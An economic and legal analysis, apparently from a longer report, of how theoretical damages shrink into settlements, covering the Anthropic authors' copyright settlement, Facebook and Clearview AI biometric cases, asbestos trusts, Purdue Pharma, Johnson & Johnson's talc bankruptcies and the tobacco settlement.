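Two years after Posner's court broke up the class in the haemophilia litigation, the manufacturers agreed to pay roughly 6,000 people about $100,000 each. The total of about $600 million was around five times his guess for separate trials, but about a third of the $1.9 billion that the class claim was worth on his figures. The companies felt pressure to settle even without a certified class.

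David Rosenberg, a Harvard law professor, gave the main reply in a series of articles, including *Mass Tort Class Actions: What Defendants Have and Plaintiffs Don't* (2000). A company facing thousands of suits over one product already has the benefits of aggregation, because it prepares a single defence and spreads the cost over every case, while each plaintiff can spend only what one claim justifies. That imbalance might partly explain the twelve wins out of thirteen. Rosenberg also thought a company should face all its customers' losses at once, because it decides how safe to make a product for all of them together.

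His argument is strongest where each loss is small. At $83 million, the Joint Juice award would have come to $1,765 a household, which implies about 47,000 households that had spent an average of $32 each, far too little for any of them to sue alone. His argument is weaker for injuries and deaths, where a single claim can be worth millions. Copyright claims fall in between. One author might sue for the top rate of $150,000, but Wolters Kluwer thinks the legal fees would probably far exceed what she won.

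Both men could be right, because Posner was concerned with the size of the gamble and Rosenberg with the number of claims. A court could try the common question before several juries and average their answers. The expected payment would stay the same, and a single verdict would be less likely to ruin the defendant.

### Bargaining with a company that might fail

Plaintiffs can also end up with less by winning a judgment larger than the developer can pay. For example, a developer might be able to pay $5 billion over several years and stay in business, but a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt it. Customers and researchers would leave, secured lenders would be paid first, and the claimants might collect $3 billion years later. Even plaintiffs who were certain of winning the $20 billion should accept a $4 billion settlement instead.

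The owners have more to lose than the plaintiffs could collect. If they think the business is worth $60 billion, they would pay far more than $4 billion to keep it, provided they could raise the money. A high valuation therefore raises the owners' maximum offer but not the minimum the plaintiffs would accept. The size of the settlement depends on which side is more afraid of a trial.

The lawyers for the class may well have more reason to settle than its members do. An author with $3,000 at stake can gamble on a bigger verdict, but a law firm that has worked unpaid for years may not want to. *Federal Court Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the lawyers in the Anthropic case asked for $187.5 million and the judge awarded $101.6 million. Their hours were worth about $27 million at a fair rate, so the award was 3.75 times that amount.

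Suppose a trial would have taken another $20 million worth of hours, with an even chance of winning $10 billion. The class would have won $5 billion on average, more than three times the settlement. If the lawyers were paid the same multiple of the value of their hours, they would have received about $177 million if they won and nothing if they lost, or $88 million on average, so they would have been better off settling. A judge might reward a bigger win with a bigger multiple, but the lawyers could not have relied on that.

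The requirement that a judge approve the settlement is supposed to protect the class from this conflict. The judge in the Anthropic case weighed the risk of losing at trial and the risk that a huge verdict would violate due process. By that stage, though, the lawyers on both sides want the deal, and only the objectors argue against it.

Attorneys general also settle for guaranteed sums, even though they don't depend on a share of the fund. Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, according to Hendricks. New Mexico held out and won $25 billion, which it may never collect in full.

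### How $70 billion can become $1.5 billion

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has copied 700,000 works, and the law allows up to $100,000 for each.

| Step | Assumption | What the claim is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 700,000 works at $100,000 | $70bn |
| Class definition | 500,000 works qualify | $50bn |
| Choice of rate | The jury awards $20,000 a work | $10bn |
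| Constitutional limits and appeal | Even chance that a court cuts this to $5,000 a work, or $2.5bn | $6.25bn on average |
| Ability to pay | Claimants can collect no more than $6bn | $4.25bn on average |
| Merits | 40% chance of winning | $1.7bn |
| Delay | Three years' wait, at 5% a year | About $1.5bn |

The claimants should therefore accept anything above about $1.5 billion, or 2% of the maximum. The developer's limited assets explain little of the discount. If it could pay any judgment in full, the same calculation would give about $2.2 billion, or 3%.

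The company's owners might be willing to pay much more to settle. They face a 20% chance of a $10 billion judgment that the company cannot pay. If that judgment would cost them a business they value at $60 billion, their expected loss is $12 billion. A $1.5 billion settlement would then be a bargain for them, and an $8 billion settlement would look like the coercion Posner feared, even though it is only 11% of the maximum.

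Whether Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is enough to deter copying depends on the harm. If a licence would have cost $500 per work, the owners of all 700,000 works lost $350 million, and the settlement is more than four times that. If a licence would have cost $5,000, they lost $3.5 billion, and the settlement is less than half of that. The settlement ratio is 2% either way. A developer deciding whether to copy would also allow for the chance that nobody finds out. If only a quarter of such copying is discovered, the expected settlement is $375 million, barely enough to cover the smaller harm.

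The effect on deterrence also depends on why the maximum was discounted. Cutting the rate from $100,000 to $20,000 doesn't weaken deterrence if each owner lost $500, but leaving 200,000 works out of the class does if their owners lost as much as everyone else. Discounting for a 40% chance of winning is fair when the copying may have been lawful, but it lets the developer pay too little when the copying was unlawful and merely hard to prove.

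Suppose that the $70 billion is the actual loss from an accident. A judge would have no statutory rate to lower, and the constitutional limit on damages beyond the harm would not apply. With the same $6 billion in collectible assets, the same 40% chance of winning and the same delay, the victims' claim is worth about $2.1 billion. The developer would settle for about 3% of the harm, a slightly higher ratio than in the copying case.

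## Class actions: what the law allowed and what was paid

The odds in the $70 billion example were invented. In real cases each side keeps its estimate of the odds private, so outsiders can only compare what the law allowed with what the defendant paid and search the court record for reasons the two differ. For AI developers, the most useful record is from the Anthropic case, which covers the period from the first download to the lawyers' hours.

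### What Anthropic copied

Anthropic was founded in January 2021, and by the end of February one of its founders, Ben Mann, had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. He took at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could have bought books from many places, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

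Anthropic changed how it acquired books in early 2024, some months before anyone sued, but it kept the pirated files. It hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find a lawful supply of books. Turvey emailed a few publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

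Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and Anthropic asked Judge Alsup to rule that all its copying was fair use. In June 2025 he held that copying books to train Claude was fair use, because the purpose was so different from that of a book and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. He refused to rule that the pirated library was fair use, because every stolen copy took the place of a sale and Anthropic meant to keep the files forever, including those it had decided never to use for training. That part of the case was to go to a jury.

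The ruling attached liability to the part of Anthropic's conduct that was cheapest to avoid. The company spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, which suggests a low price per book. If buying and scanning cost $20 a book, five million books would have cost $100 million. The settlement was 15 times that, so buying has the lower expected cost for any developer that sees more than a one-in-fifteen chance of paying such a sum.

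Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million, and Mann downloaded Library Genesis the next month. Buying the same books would have used up most of that money, and a court could not have taken much more from the company. At the statutory minimum of $750 a work, Anthropic would have owed the whole $124 million after about 165,000 books, and on Shavell's reasoning copying the other 4.8 million cost it nothing extra. The company could pay $1.5 billion in 2025 only because it had succeeded by then. A start-up that copied the same library and then failed would have paid the authors almost nothing, and founders know that when they decide whether to copy.

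### How six books became half a million

Six books by the three authors were in the pirate collections. At $150,000 per book, Anthropic could have owed them at most $900,000, which was trivial for a company that had raised billions of dollars by the time of the ruling. Certifying the class multiplied that maximum by about 80,000.

The timing of the negotiations suggests how much that mattered. The dates are in *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by the class's two law firms, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. Judge Alsup allowed settlement talks in May 2025, and several sessions with a mediator failed. He certified the class on 17 July. Anthropic asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling, asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, and asked both courts to halt the case in the meantime. It warned in its petition of "hundreds of billions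 of dollars in statutory damages", as MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors* reported, and described the litigation as a "death knell", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 11 August, Alsup refused to halt the case. Two weeks later, the parties reached a deal through a new mediator. The Ninth Circuit had not yet answered, and the trial was due to start on 1 December.

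The sequence fits Posner's theory but isn't clean evidence for it, because the June ruling also came between the failed talks and the successful ones, and it removed Anthropic's best defence for the pirated files. A company without a defence might also have settled even if it faced no class, though for far less.

Anthropic had no clear list of the works it had taken and cited that as a reason not to certify a class. The plaintiffs' experts identified 482,460 works by matching the pirate sites' catalogues against copyright registrations. The settlement covered up to 500,000 works for the same price, so Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more and been released from those claims at no extra cost. It added none, which the class's lawyers took as a sign that the list was nearly complete.

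Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) and reports in other outlets put Anthropic's possible exposure at $1 trillion, a much larger figure that applies the top rate to all seven million downloads. That was never a realistic maximum, because copyright law awards damages per work, however many copies the infringer makes. For example, 22 of the downloads were copies of the three authors' six books. Anthropic used an estimate of five million different works when it argued against the class. The class was narrower still, because of the registration requirement and because Judge Alsup left out the Books3 collection.

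The share Anthropic paid therefore depends on what one counts and which rate one applies. The lowest rate in the table, $200, applies to an "innocent" infringer who had good reason to think the copying was lawful.

| What is counted | Rate per work | Total | $1.5bn as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million downloaded copies | $150,000 | $1.05tn | 0.1% |
| 5 million different works | $150,000 | $750bn | 0.2% |
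| 482,460 works in the class | $150,000 (top rate, willful) | $72.4bn | 2.1% |
| 482,460 works in the class | $30,000 (top rate, ordinary) | $14.5bn | 10% |
| 482,460 works in the class | $750 (minimum, ordinary) | $362m | about 4 times |
| 482,460 works in the class | $200 (minimum, innocent) | $96m | about 15 times |

A jury could have chosen almost any row in the lower half of the table. To get more than $30,000 a work, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that Anthropic knew it was infringing or was reckless about it. They had good evidence, since Mann knew that the sites were pirate libraries and the company later became less keen on training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Anthropic could have answered that the law was unsettled. The federal judge in the case against Meta had treated very similar downloading as part of a fair use, so it would have been hard to call Anthropic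 unreasonable for believing that its own downloading was lawful.

### The terms

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, and $3,000 for each work beyond 500,000 if the list grew that long. That clause is the closest thing in the public record to a price per book, so at least at the settlement stage, the amount owed increased with the number of works copied.

The payment schedule was partly tied to Anthropic's fundraising. The company owed $300 million on preliminary approval and $300 million on final approval. The last two instalments, of $450 million each, were due in September 2026 and September 2027, or sooner if Anthropic completed a large enough funding round. By March 2026 it had completed one, which brought one $450 million instalment forward. The class's lawyers evidently saw investors as the likely source of the money and wanted the class to be among the first paid when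 it arrived.

The settlement was about 0.8% of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that September, but about 9% of the money the company had raised. Anthropic had raised $17.2 billion in total by July 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*, and much of that came as credits for Amazon's and Google's cloud computing.

In return, the class released only claims over the downloading and copying of the listed works before 25 August 2025. The release doesn't cover anything Claude writes or anything Anthropic does later, and owners of books not on the list keep whatever claims they had. Judge Alsup counted the narrow release in the deal's favour when he gave preliminary approval, in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). He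 contrasted the deal with the earlier proposed Google Books settlement, which offered at most about a tenth as much per book and which another judge had rejected because it would have released future claims.

Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate sites, and every copy made from them, once no court order requires it to preserve them, but it can keep its models. The company stated that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. However, Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both, and that its models suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped using pirated books. One objector asked the court to order the models deleted. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, the judge who took over the case, replied that such requests went beyond the scope of the settlement and the remedies available under it. If the books gave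 Anthropic a head start in 2021 and 2022, the settlement did not remove it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. By some estimates, fewer than one in ten eligible people claim in a typical class action. The high rate mattered to the authors but not to Anthropic, because none of the money goes back to the company however few people claim. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that each claimed work should bring in about $3,127 after fees and costs. For most books, the author and publisher split that equally.

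The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million. They later lowered the request to 12.5%, and the judge cut the fee to 6.8%. She thought a percentage would give them a windfall, since they had settled quickly and worked few hours for a fund of that size. Even so, the award comes to almost $3,000 for every hour they had worked or expected to work. Fees don't change what a defendant pays, but that rate is probably high enough that someone will bring the next case.

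Some objectors argued that $1.5 billion was less than Anthropic had gained from the books and too little to deter companies with such high valuations. The class's lawyers responded by listing the ways they might have lost. Judge Martínez-Olguín did the same, and included a possible change in Anthropic's finances among the risks of waiting. That was the right response, because she had to decide whether the deal was fair to the class. None of the factors she had to weigh covers whether a settlement will make other companies behave better, so any deterrence is a by-product.

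Two law firms have appealed for part of the fees, and a class member has appealed over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Writer Beware warned in September 2026 that the class member's appeal could substantially delay payments to authors. Anthropic's first two instalments fell due on the judge's approvals, so an appeal alone doesn't give the company a reason to withhold them.

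### What the books would have cost

The payment of $3,000 a work was hundreds of times the class's loss if that loss is measured, as Judge Alsup measured it, by the price of a second-hand book. He had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy a book for $1 at a library sale and scan it, so he remarked at the preliminary approval hearing that damages might have been "$1 or $5 or $10".

Authors tend to compare the settlement with a licence fee. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year deal to license their books for AI training, at $5,000 a title split between author and publisher. At that price, licences for the works in the class would have cost $2.4 billion, and Anthropic paid 62% of that. But Alsup had ruled that copyright gives authors no right to be paid for training. Although he accepted that a market for such licences might develop, he held that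 losing it didn't count as harm. If he was right, the lost sale is the proper measure, and the settlement belongs firmly in case A. If a higher court decides that training needs a licence, the $1.5 billion was less than Anthropic should have paid at the HarperCollins price.

A developer thinking of downloading a pirate library would instead count every book on the site, including those whose owners can't join a class. Anthropic's settlement came to about $214 for each of the seven million copies. That is still ten times my hypothetical cost of buying and scanning a book, but only about 4% of the HarperCollins price.

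The settlement also suggests that the lawyers, who were experienced and wanted a large sum, expected awards far below the maximum of $150,000 a work. Suppose they gave themselves an even chance of winning a verdict and keeping it on appeal. Accepting about $3,100 a work then made sense only if they expected the average award to be no more than $6,200. That is 4% of the maximum and about eight times $750, the most common award in copyright cases. With a one-in-four chance, the figure rises to about $12,400.

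### The other AI copyright cases

The Anthropic class was the first that any court certified in a copyright case against an AI company, according to the lawyers who won it. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) noted that the settlement was the first from dozens of AI copyright suits when Judge Martínez-Olguín approved it. In July 2026 there was therefore no second settlement in which to compare what was paid with what the law allowed. A developer estimating what it would pay per pirated book has only this settlement to go on, which came from one judge's court and followed a ruling that no appeals court reviewed.

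Before the deadline, copyright owners submitted 350 valid requests to opt out of the settlement, covering 1,802 works. A hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own suits. Damages for all 1,802 works would be $270 million at the top rate, or 18% of what Anthropic paid for all the others, and about $5.6 million at the settlement price. The outcome should show how much of the discount came from settling in bulk, although people with strong cases are more likely to opt out.

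### Facebook and Clearview AI

Two earlier settlements arose from facial recognition software. Both mainly involved claims under an Illinois statute that forbids companies from collecting a person's biometric data without written consent. The statute sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

Facebook had scanned faces in users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. The class contained roughly 6.9 million Illinois users, and the judge, James Donato, estimated the company's potential liability at about $47 billion. He refused to approve a first settlement of $550 million, and the parties raised it to $650 million, which he approved in February 2021. The Ninth Circuit affirmed his decision in March 2022. About 1.6 million people filed claims, and each received close to $400.

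Facebook's settlement ratio was 1.4%, lower than Anthropic's. The company held around $62 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2020, so it could have paid the full $47 billion. The settlement cost it about eight days' profit. A shortage of assets can't explain a discount of more than 98%. Judge Donato instead cited the risk that a verdict of several billion dollars would not survive a due process challenge. Judge Martínez-Olguín quoted that passage five years later when she rejected objections to the Anthropic settlement.

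Clearview AI, by contrast, could have owed far more than it was worth. It had collected billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. In January 2024 its investors valued it at about $225 million. If its database held just one million Illinois residents, damages would be $5 billion at the top rate and more than four times the company's value even at the lower rate.

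Clearview couldn't pay a meaningful sum in cash, so it gave the class a stake of about 23% in the company. A federal judge in Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman, approved the deal in March 2025. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's 2024 valuation, but the class collects only if Clearview goes public, is sold or is wound up, unless the retired judge who looks after the class's interest asks instead for 17% of the company's revenue up to September 2027. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal did not make Clearview stop the conduct it was sued over. The victims now profit if more police forces buy the product they sued over, a conflict that matters for any plan to pay claimants in shares.

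| Defendant | Theoretical maximum | Payment | Settlement ratio | Payment as a share of firm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $72.4bn | $1.5bn | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | about $47bn | $650m | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Clearview AI | $5bn, if one million Illinois residents were in the database | 23% stake, about $52m on paper | 1% | 23% |

The ratios are similar, but the share of the firm that changed hands varies by a factor of more than 200. Facebook's owners would barely have noticed the payment, while Clearview's gave up nearly a quarter of their company. So a ratio of 1% or 2% is a poor guide to how much a settlement hurt, and the theoretical maximum is a poor guide to what a similar firm should expect to pay. Clearview's figure is only illustrative, and these three famous cases aren't representative, because judges dismiss many class actions and other defendants settle for sums that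 go unreported.

### Larger samples

The longest run of comparable figures comes from a different kind of lawsuit, in which shareholders sue a company for misleading them. The consulting firm Cornerstone Research reviews these settlements every year. In the early 2020s, the median settlement was usually between 4% and 8% of the damages Cornerstone estimated. The percentage fell as estimated damages rose, and the largest cases tend to settle for only a few percent.

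Securities law sets no fixed sum per violation, so this ratio, unlike Anthropic's, compares the payment with an estimate of what investors lost. At 5%, a company paid five cents for each dollar of loss, whereas Anthropic paid 2% of a maximum that may have been hundreds of times the loss. On the face of it, this suggests that companies in case B might pay only a small share of the harm, since victims there also ask for their actual losses.

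However, Cornerstone calculates the damages with a simplified formula based on falls in the share price, and plaintiffs' experts might arrive at quite different numbers. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the lie. Not every dollar an investor loses is a loss to society, because whoever sold the overpriced shares gained it. The sample also contains only cases that settled, and courts dismiss roughly half of all securities class actions, so the average payment across all suits filed is lower still. Nobody can tell from the settlements how many companies told the truth because they feared being sued, which is the effect that matters most.

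Medical malpractice claims show what happens when the harm exceeds the defendant's insurance. *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments* (Zeiler and colleagues, 2007) uses records from 1990 to 2003 that Texas required insurers to file when they closed a claim with a payment above a modest threshold. The records include each doctor's policy limit. Payments seldom exceeded that limit, even when the injury was clearly worth more, and doctors rarely paid anything themselves.

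Most doctors own assets beyond their insurance, but claimants' lawyers usually didn't pursue them, presumably because seizing a house or a pension is slow and Texas law protects much of both. If lawyers treated AI developers the same way, the collectible assets, *W*, in the formula for expected payments would shrink towards the size of the insurance policy, and a developer could reduce its exposure by buying less cover.

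The comparison has limits because a doctor's patients sue one at a time, and no single claim justifies years of searching for assets. A class with billions at stake can afford the search, and a company has no home that the law protects from creditors. Anthropic's settlement schedule included a claim on future funding rounds, which went well beyond any insurance policy. The Texas records also leave out claims that closed without payment, and they can't show whether doctors with small policies took less care. They do show that lawyers habitually settle for the money that is readily available. Thousands of injured people suing one developer separately, as they would in a mass tort, would be closer to the doctors' patients than to the authors who sued Anthropic.

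## Mass torts and defendants that ran out of money

People who sue over an illness or a death seek compensation for their actual losses, so a mass tort can put a profitable company into case B. Asbestos lawsuits did this to dozens of American companies, and opioid lawsuits did it to Purdue Pharma, which sold the painkiller OxyContin. Johnson & Johnson could afford its lawsuits but tried to use bankruptcy anyway. The cigarette makers agreed to the largest settlement and paid it out of future sales.

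### Asbestos

Builders used asbestos, a fibrous mineral, for insulation and fireproofing. Breathing the fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades later and is nearly always fatal. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 with about 16,500 suits pending. It was worth about $1.1 billion on paper, but it expected asbestos claims to cost around $2 billion.

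The court's solution became the model for other companies. A trust took over every asbestos claim, including those of people who had not yet fallen ill, in exchange for insurance money and most of the company's shares. The company left bankruptcy free of those claims. The trust began paying in 1988 but almost ran out of cash within two years because far more people filed claims than the planners had expected. It paid 10% of each claim's value from 1995 and 5% from 2001. Berkshire Hathaway bought Johns Manville that year, and the company still makes insulation.

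Congress added this arrangement to the bankruptcy code in 1994, only for asbestos cases. More than 140 companies have filed for bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos, according to the litigation journal Mealey's. GAO (2011), the audit office of the US Congress, counted 60 trusts created since 1988, with about $37 billion in combined assets.

An asbestos trust values each claim based on what the company paid to settle similar ones before it went bankrupt, then pays a fixed percentage of that value. RAND's 2010 survey of the largest trusts found a median percentage of 25%, with a range from 1.1% to 100%. For mesothelioma, the median standard value was $126,000 and the median payment was $27,000. Asbestos defendants and insurers helped fund the survey, but the figures come from public documents, and most of the trusts checked their own entries.

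A payment of 25% doesn't mean that victims recovered a quarter of their losses, because the value it is based on is a settlement figure, already discounted for the chance of losing at trial. A payment of $27,000 is about 0.3% of the roughly $10 million at which US regulators value preventing one death. But a worker who handled several companies' products can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent. The trusts don't publish payments by person, so outsiders can't work out each worker's total.

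Payment percentages also change, because trustees have to estimate how many people will fall ill. *Dubious Distribution*, by the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group that favours defendants, reports that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 later paid an average of 60% of what they had paid that year. Other trusts have raised their percentages. *Three Asbestos Trusts Bump Up Payment Percentages* (Strand, 2023) reports that one went from 11.5% to 16.5%.

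### Dividing a fund that is too small

If everyone sues separately, the first plaintiffs to win take their full damages and the last may get nothing. One way to prevent this is a limited-fund class action, in which the court treats the defendant's money as a fixed pot, divides it, and lets nobody opt out.

Fibreboard, another asbestos company, tried this in 1993 with a fund of $1.535 billion. Its insurers put in nearly all the money. Fibreboard, which the trial court valued at about $235 million, contributed $500,000 of its own. The Supreme Court rejected the deal 7–2 in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999). The lawyers had agreed on the size of the fund without proving that no more was available, and they had left out tens of thousands of claimants who had separate, often better, settlements. Fibreboard had also kept almost all of its value, whereas in the older cases that the procedure was based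 on, the claimants received the entire inadequate fund.

The Court did not rule out limited-fund classes for mass torts, but a company that wants one now has to hand over more or less everything it has. That would be difficult for an AI developer, because its main asset is the profit investors expect it to make, which is hard to value. Even Fibreboard was hard to value. Owens Corning bought it in 1997 for about $515 million, more than double the trial court's estimate of its worth, although the promise of an end to the lawsuits probably explains some of the difference. Owens Corning itself went bankrupt in 2000 because of asbestos claims.

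That leaves bankruptcy as the main route. A filing halts the lawsuits, and the creditors, including people with injury claims, vote on a plan for dividing the assets. In principle the owners come last and keep nothing unless everyone ahead of them is paid or agrees to take less. But Purdue's owners had taken most of the money out before the company filed.

### Purdue Pharma

Purdue introduced OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it as less prone to abuse than other opioids. Members of the Sackler family owned the company and sat on its board. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal felony over that marketing, and the family had reason to expect more lawsuits. Over the next decade it withdrew about $11 billion from the company. According to the Supreme Court, the family took up to 70% of revenue in some years under what insiders called a "milking" programme, and Purdue's total assets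 fell by 75% (summarised in Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*). Nearly half of the money went on taxes (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*).

When Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, it faced about 2,600 lawsuits. Creditors filed claims for more than $40 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. An expert witness for the states and cities put the liability at no more than $8.8 trillion. Liquidating the company would have raised at most $3.4 billion, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation of the Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11* (2025). The federal government would have taken $2 billion of that as a criminal forfeiture. In all but one of the scenarios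 Purdue's adviser tested, states, cities and injured people would have received nothing.

Purdue's creditors needed the Sackler family's money. Lawyers can ask a court to reverse payments that a company made to its owners while it was insolvent or in order to cheat creditors, but only for a limited number of years back. Purdue's expert identified 37 transfers worth $1.4 billion for which he thought the owners had given no reasonable value. The family's experts replied that the company had been solvent until the lawsuits multiplied in 2017, that $4.6 billion had gone to legitimate taxes, and that courts in Jersey might put some of the family's trusts beyond creditors' reach. The solvency argument matters in other cases too, because a company that has done enormous harm can look solvent until its victims start to sue.

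The first plan, in 2021, gave the Sacklers immunity from all civil opioid claims, even those of people who objected, in return for a payment that later rose to as much as $6 billion. The Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). The majority held that bankruptcy discharges the debts of those who file for it, and the Sacklers had not filed. Howe explains in *Supreme Court blocks OxyContin bankruptcy plan* that the justices pointed to the special provision for asbestos as evidence that Congress had not allowed such releases elsewhere. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that victims might now never recover anything.

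The family instead raised its contribution to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion, and each claimant could either release the Sacklers in return for a larger payment or keep the right to sue them. The plan took effect on 1 May 2026 and provides about $7.4 billion in cash, including up to $865 million for individual victims. If all of the roughly 58,000 injury claimants who voted on the plan qualified, that would be about $15,000 each. The ruling thus increased the family's payment but delayed the plan by nearly two more years.

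Creditors will recover less than 0.1% of the expert's upper estimate, but that estimate is a poor measure of the harm Purdue caused. The company made only a fraction of the pills, and according to a Hoover Institution commentary, many of the claims would have failed in court, such as those involving people who took the drug recreationally and knew the risk. Howe notes that nearly a quarter of a million people died of prescription opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2019. If Purdue was responsible for only one in twenty of those deaths, and each counts as a $10 million loss, the harm was $125 billion and the plan covers 6% of it. This was case B on any plausible estimate of the harm.

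The family lost the company, which now belongs to a foundation under the name Knoa Pharma. The family's payments run over 15 years. *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (California Attorney General's Office) gives the early instalments as $1.5 billion at once and about $1.4 billion over the next three years. If the rest arrives in equal parts, the total is worth about $5 billion today at a 5% discount rate. The Sacklers kept about $6 billion of their withdrawals after tax and had the use of it for years. They will therefore return most of that money, but probably not what they earned on it or the profits from before 2008. The settlement money is being collected, though. In October 2026 a judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion to help fund the settlement, according to *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander,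 2026).

The federal government gave up most of its penalties against Purdue Pharma. Purdue had agreed to $5.3 billion in criminal fines and forfeitures and $2.8 billion in civil liabilities, but the government will collect $225 million, according to PBS's *A criminal sentence for OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma clears the way*. Collecting more would have left less for the victims. Once a firm owes more than it is worth, adding a fine to compensation mostly changes who gets paid.

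### Johnson & Johnson's talc

Thousands of women have sued Johnson & Johnson, claiming that asbestos in its talcum powder gave them cancer. The company denies it. In 2018 a St Louis jury awarded 22 plaintiffs $4.69 billion. An appeals court cut that to $2.1 billion, and in June 2021, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Johnson & Johnson paid about $2.5 billion, including interest.

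That October the company used a Texas law that lets a business split in two and choose which half gets which debts. It put the talc claims, then about 38,000, into a new company called LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Lawyers call this the "Texas two-step". The other half kept selling consumer products, and the filing stopped nearly all talc trials while the courts considered it.

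Johnson & Johnson had promised LTL up to about $61.5 billion in funding to answer the charge that it was abandoning claimants. In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out LTL's bankruptcy because a company with that much backing was not in financial distress. LTL filed again that April, about two hours after the bankruptcy court dismissed the first case, with a weaker guarantee and an offer of $8.9 billion. A judge dismissed that case too. A third attempt, in Texas through another subsidiary, failed in March 2025 because Judge Christopher Lopez found serious faults in the claimants' vote and releases of the kind *Harrington* had ruled out. Johnson & Johnson went back to fighting the cases at trial.

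The company was worth more than $400 billion and offered about 2% of that, so lack of money didn't limit the offer. Bankruptcy would have capped the total payout and kept the claims away from juries, whose verdicts had varied enormously. So part of bankruptcy's appeal was certainty, which Posner thought defendants were paying too much for.

Other companies may fare better, depending on where they file. The Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, dismisses such cases only if the filing was in bad faith and a reorganisation would be futile. Bestwall, which the paper company Georgia-Pacific created to hold its asbestos claims, filed there in 2017 and still had no approved plan eight years later. A rich parent such as Alphabet could in principle do the same with its AI liabilities if it persuaded a court that the new company was in real financial trouble and that the parent had not stripped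 it of assets.

*Harrington* still allows owners to buy releases from claimants who agree. Courts have not settled what counts as agreement, and Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event* reports that bankruptcy judges continue to grapple with the ruling. Investors who took money out of an AI developer could contribute to its bankruptcy plan in exchange for releases, but only from victims who individually agreed.

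### Tobacco, paid for by future smokers

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states that had sued over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They could never have raised that much by selling their factories. The two biggest companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the settlement and the owners kept their companies.

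A defendant that stays in business can therefore pay far more than its collectible assets, if the claimants will wait. But the $206 billion tobacco settlement came to about $8 billion a year, or about 5% of the $157 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated smoking caused in annual health-related losses in the late 1990s. The settlement did leave individual smokers free to sue. It probably did more to reduce smoking than to hurt the companies' finances, because higher prices lead people to smoke less.

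The states had also tied their income to the companies' survival, since the payments fall if cigarette sales do. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general who had once sued it then asked the court to accept a smaller bond. Clearview's victims similarly have a financial interest in the survival of the company they sued, because they own a stake in it.

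| Defendant | Claims | Means | Payment | Share of claims met | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns-Manville | 16,500 suits; about $2bn expected | about $1.1bn | Trust holding most of the shares, plus insurance money | 10% from 1995, 5% from 2001 | Lost most of the company |
| Purdue | Up to $8.8tn | At most $3.4bn, plus the family's wealth | $7.4bn | Under 0.1% | Lost the company; owe up to $7bn |
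| Johnson & Johnson | 38,000 in 2021, more later | Over $400bn | $2.5bn for one verdict; $8.9bn offer failed | All of that judgment; most claims open | Kept the company |
| Cigarette makers | Health costs of 46 states | Future sales | $206bn over 25 years | About 5% of yearly losses from smoking | Kept the companies |

### How these cases bear on deterrence

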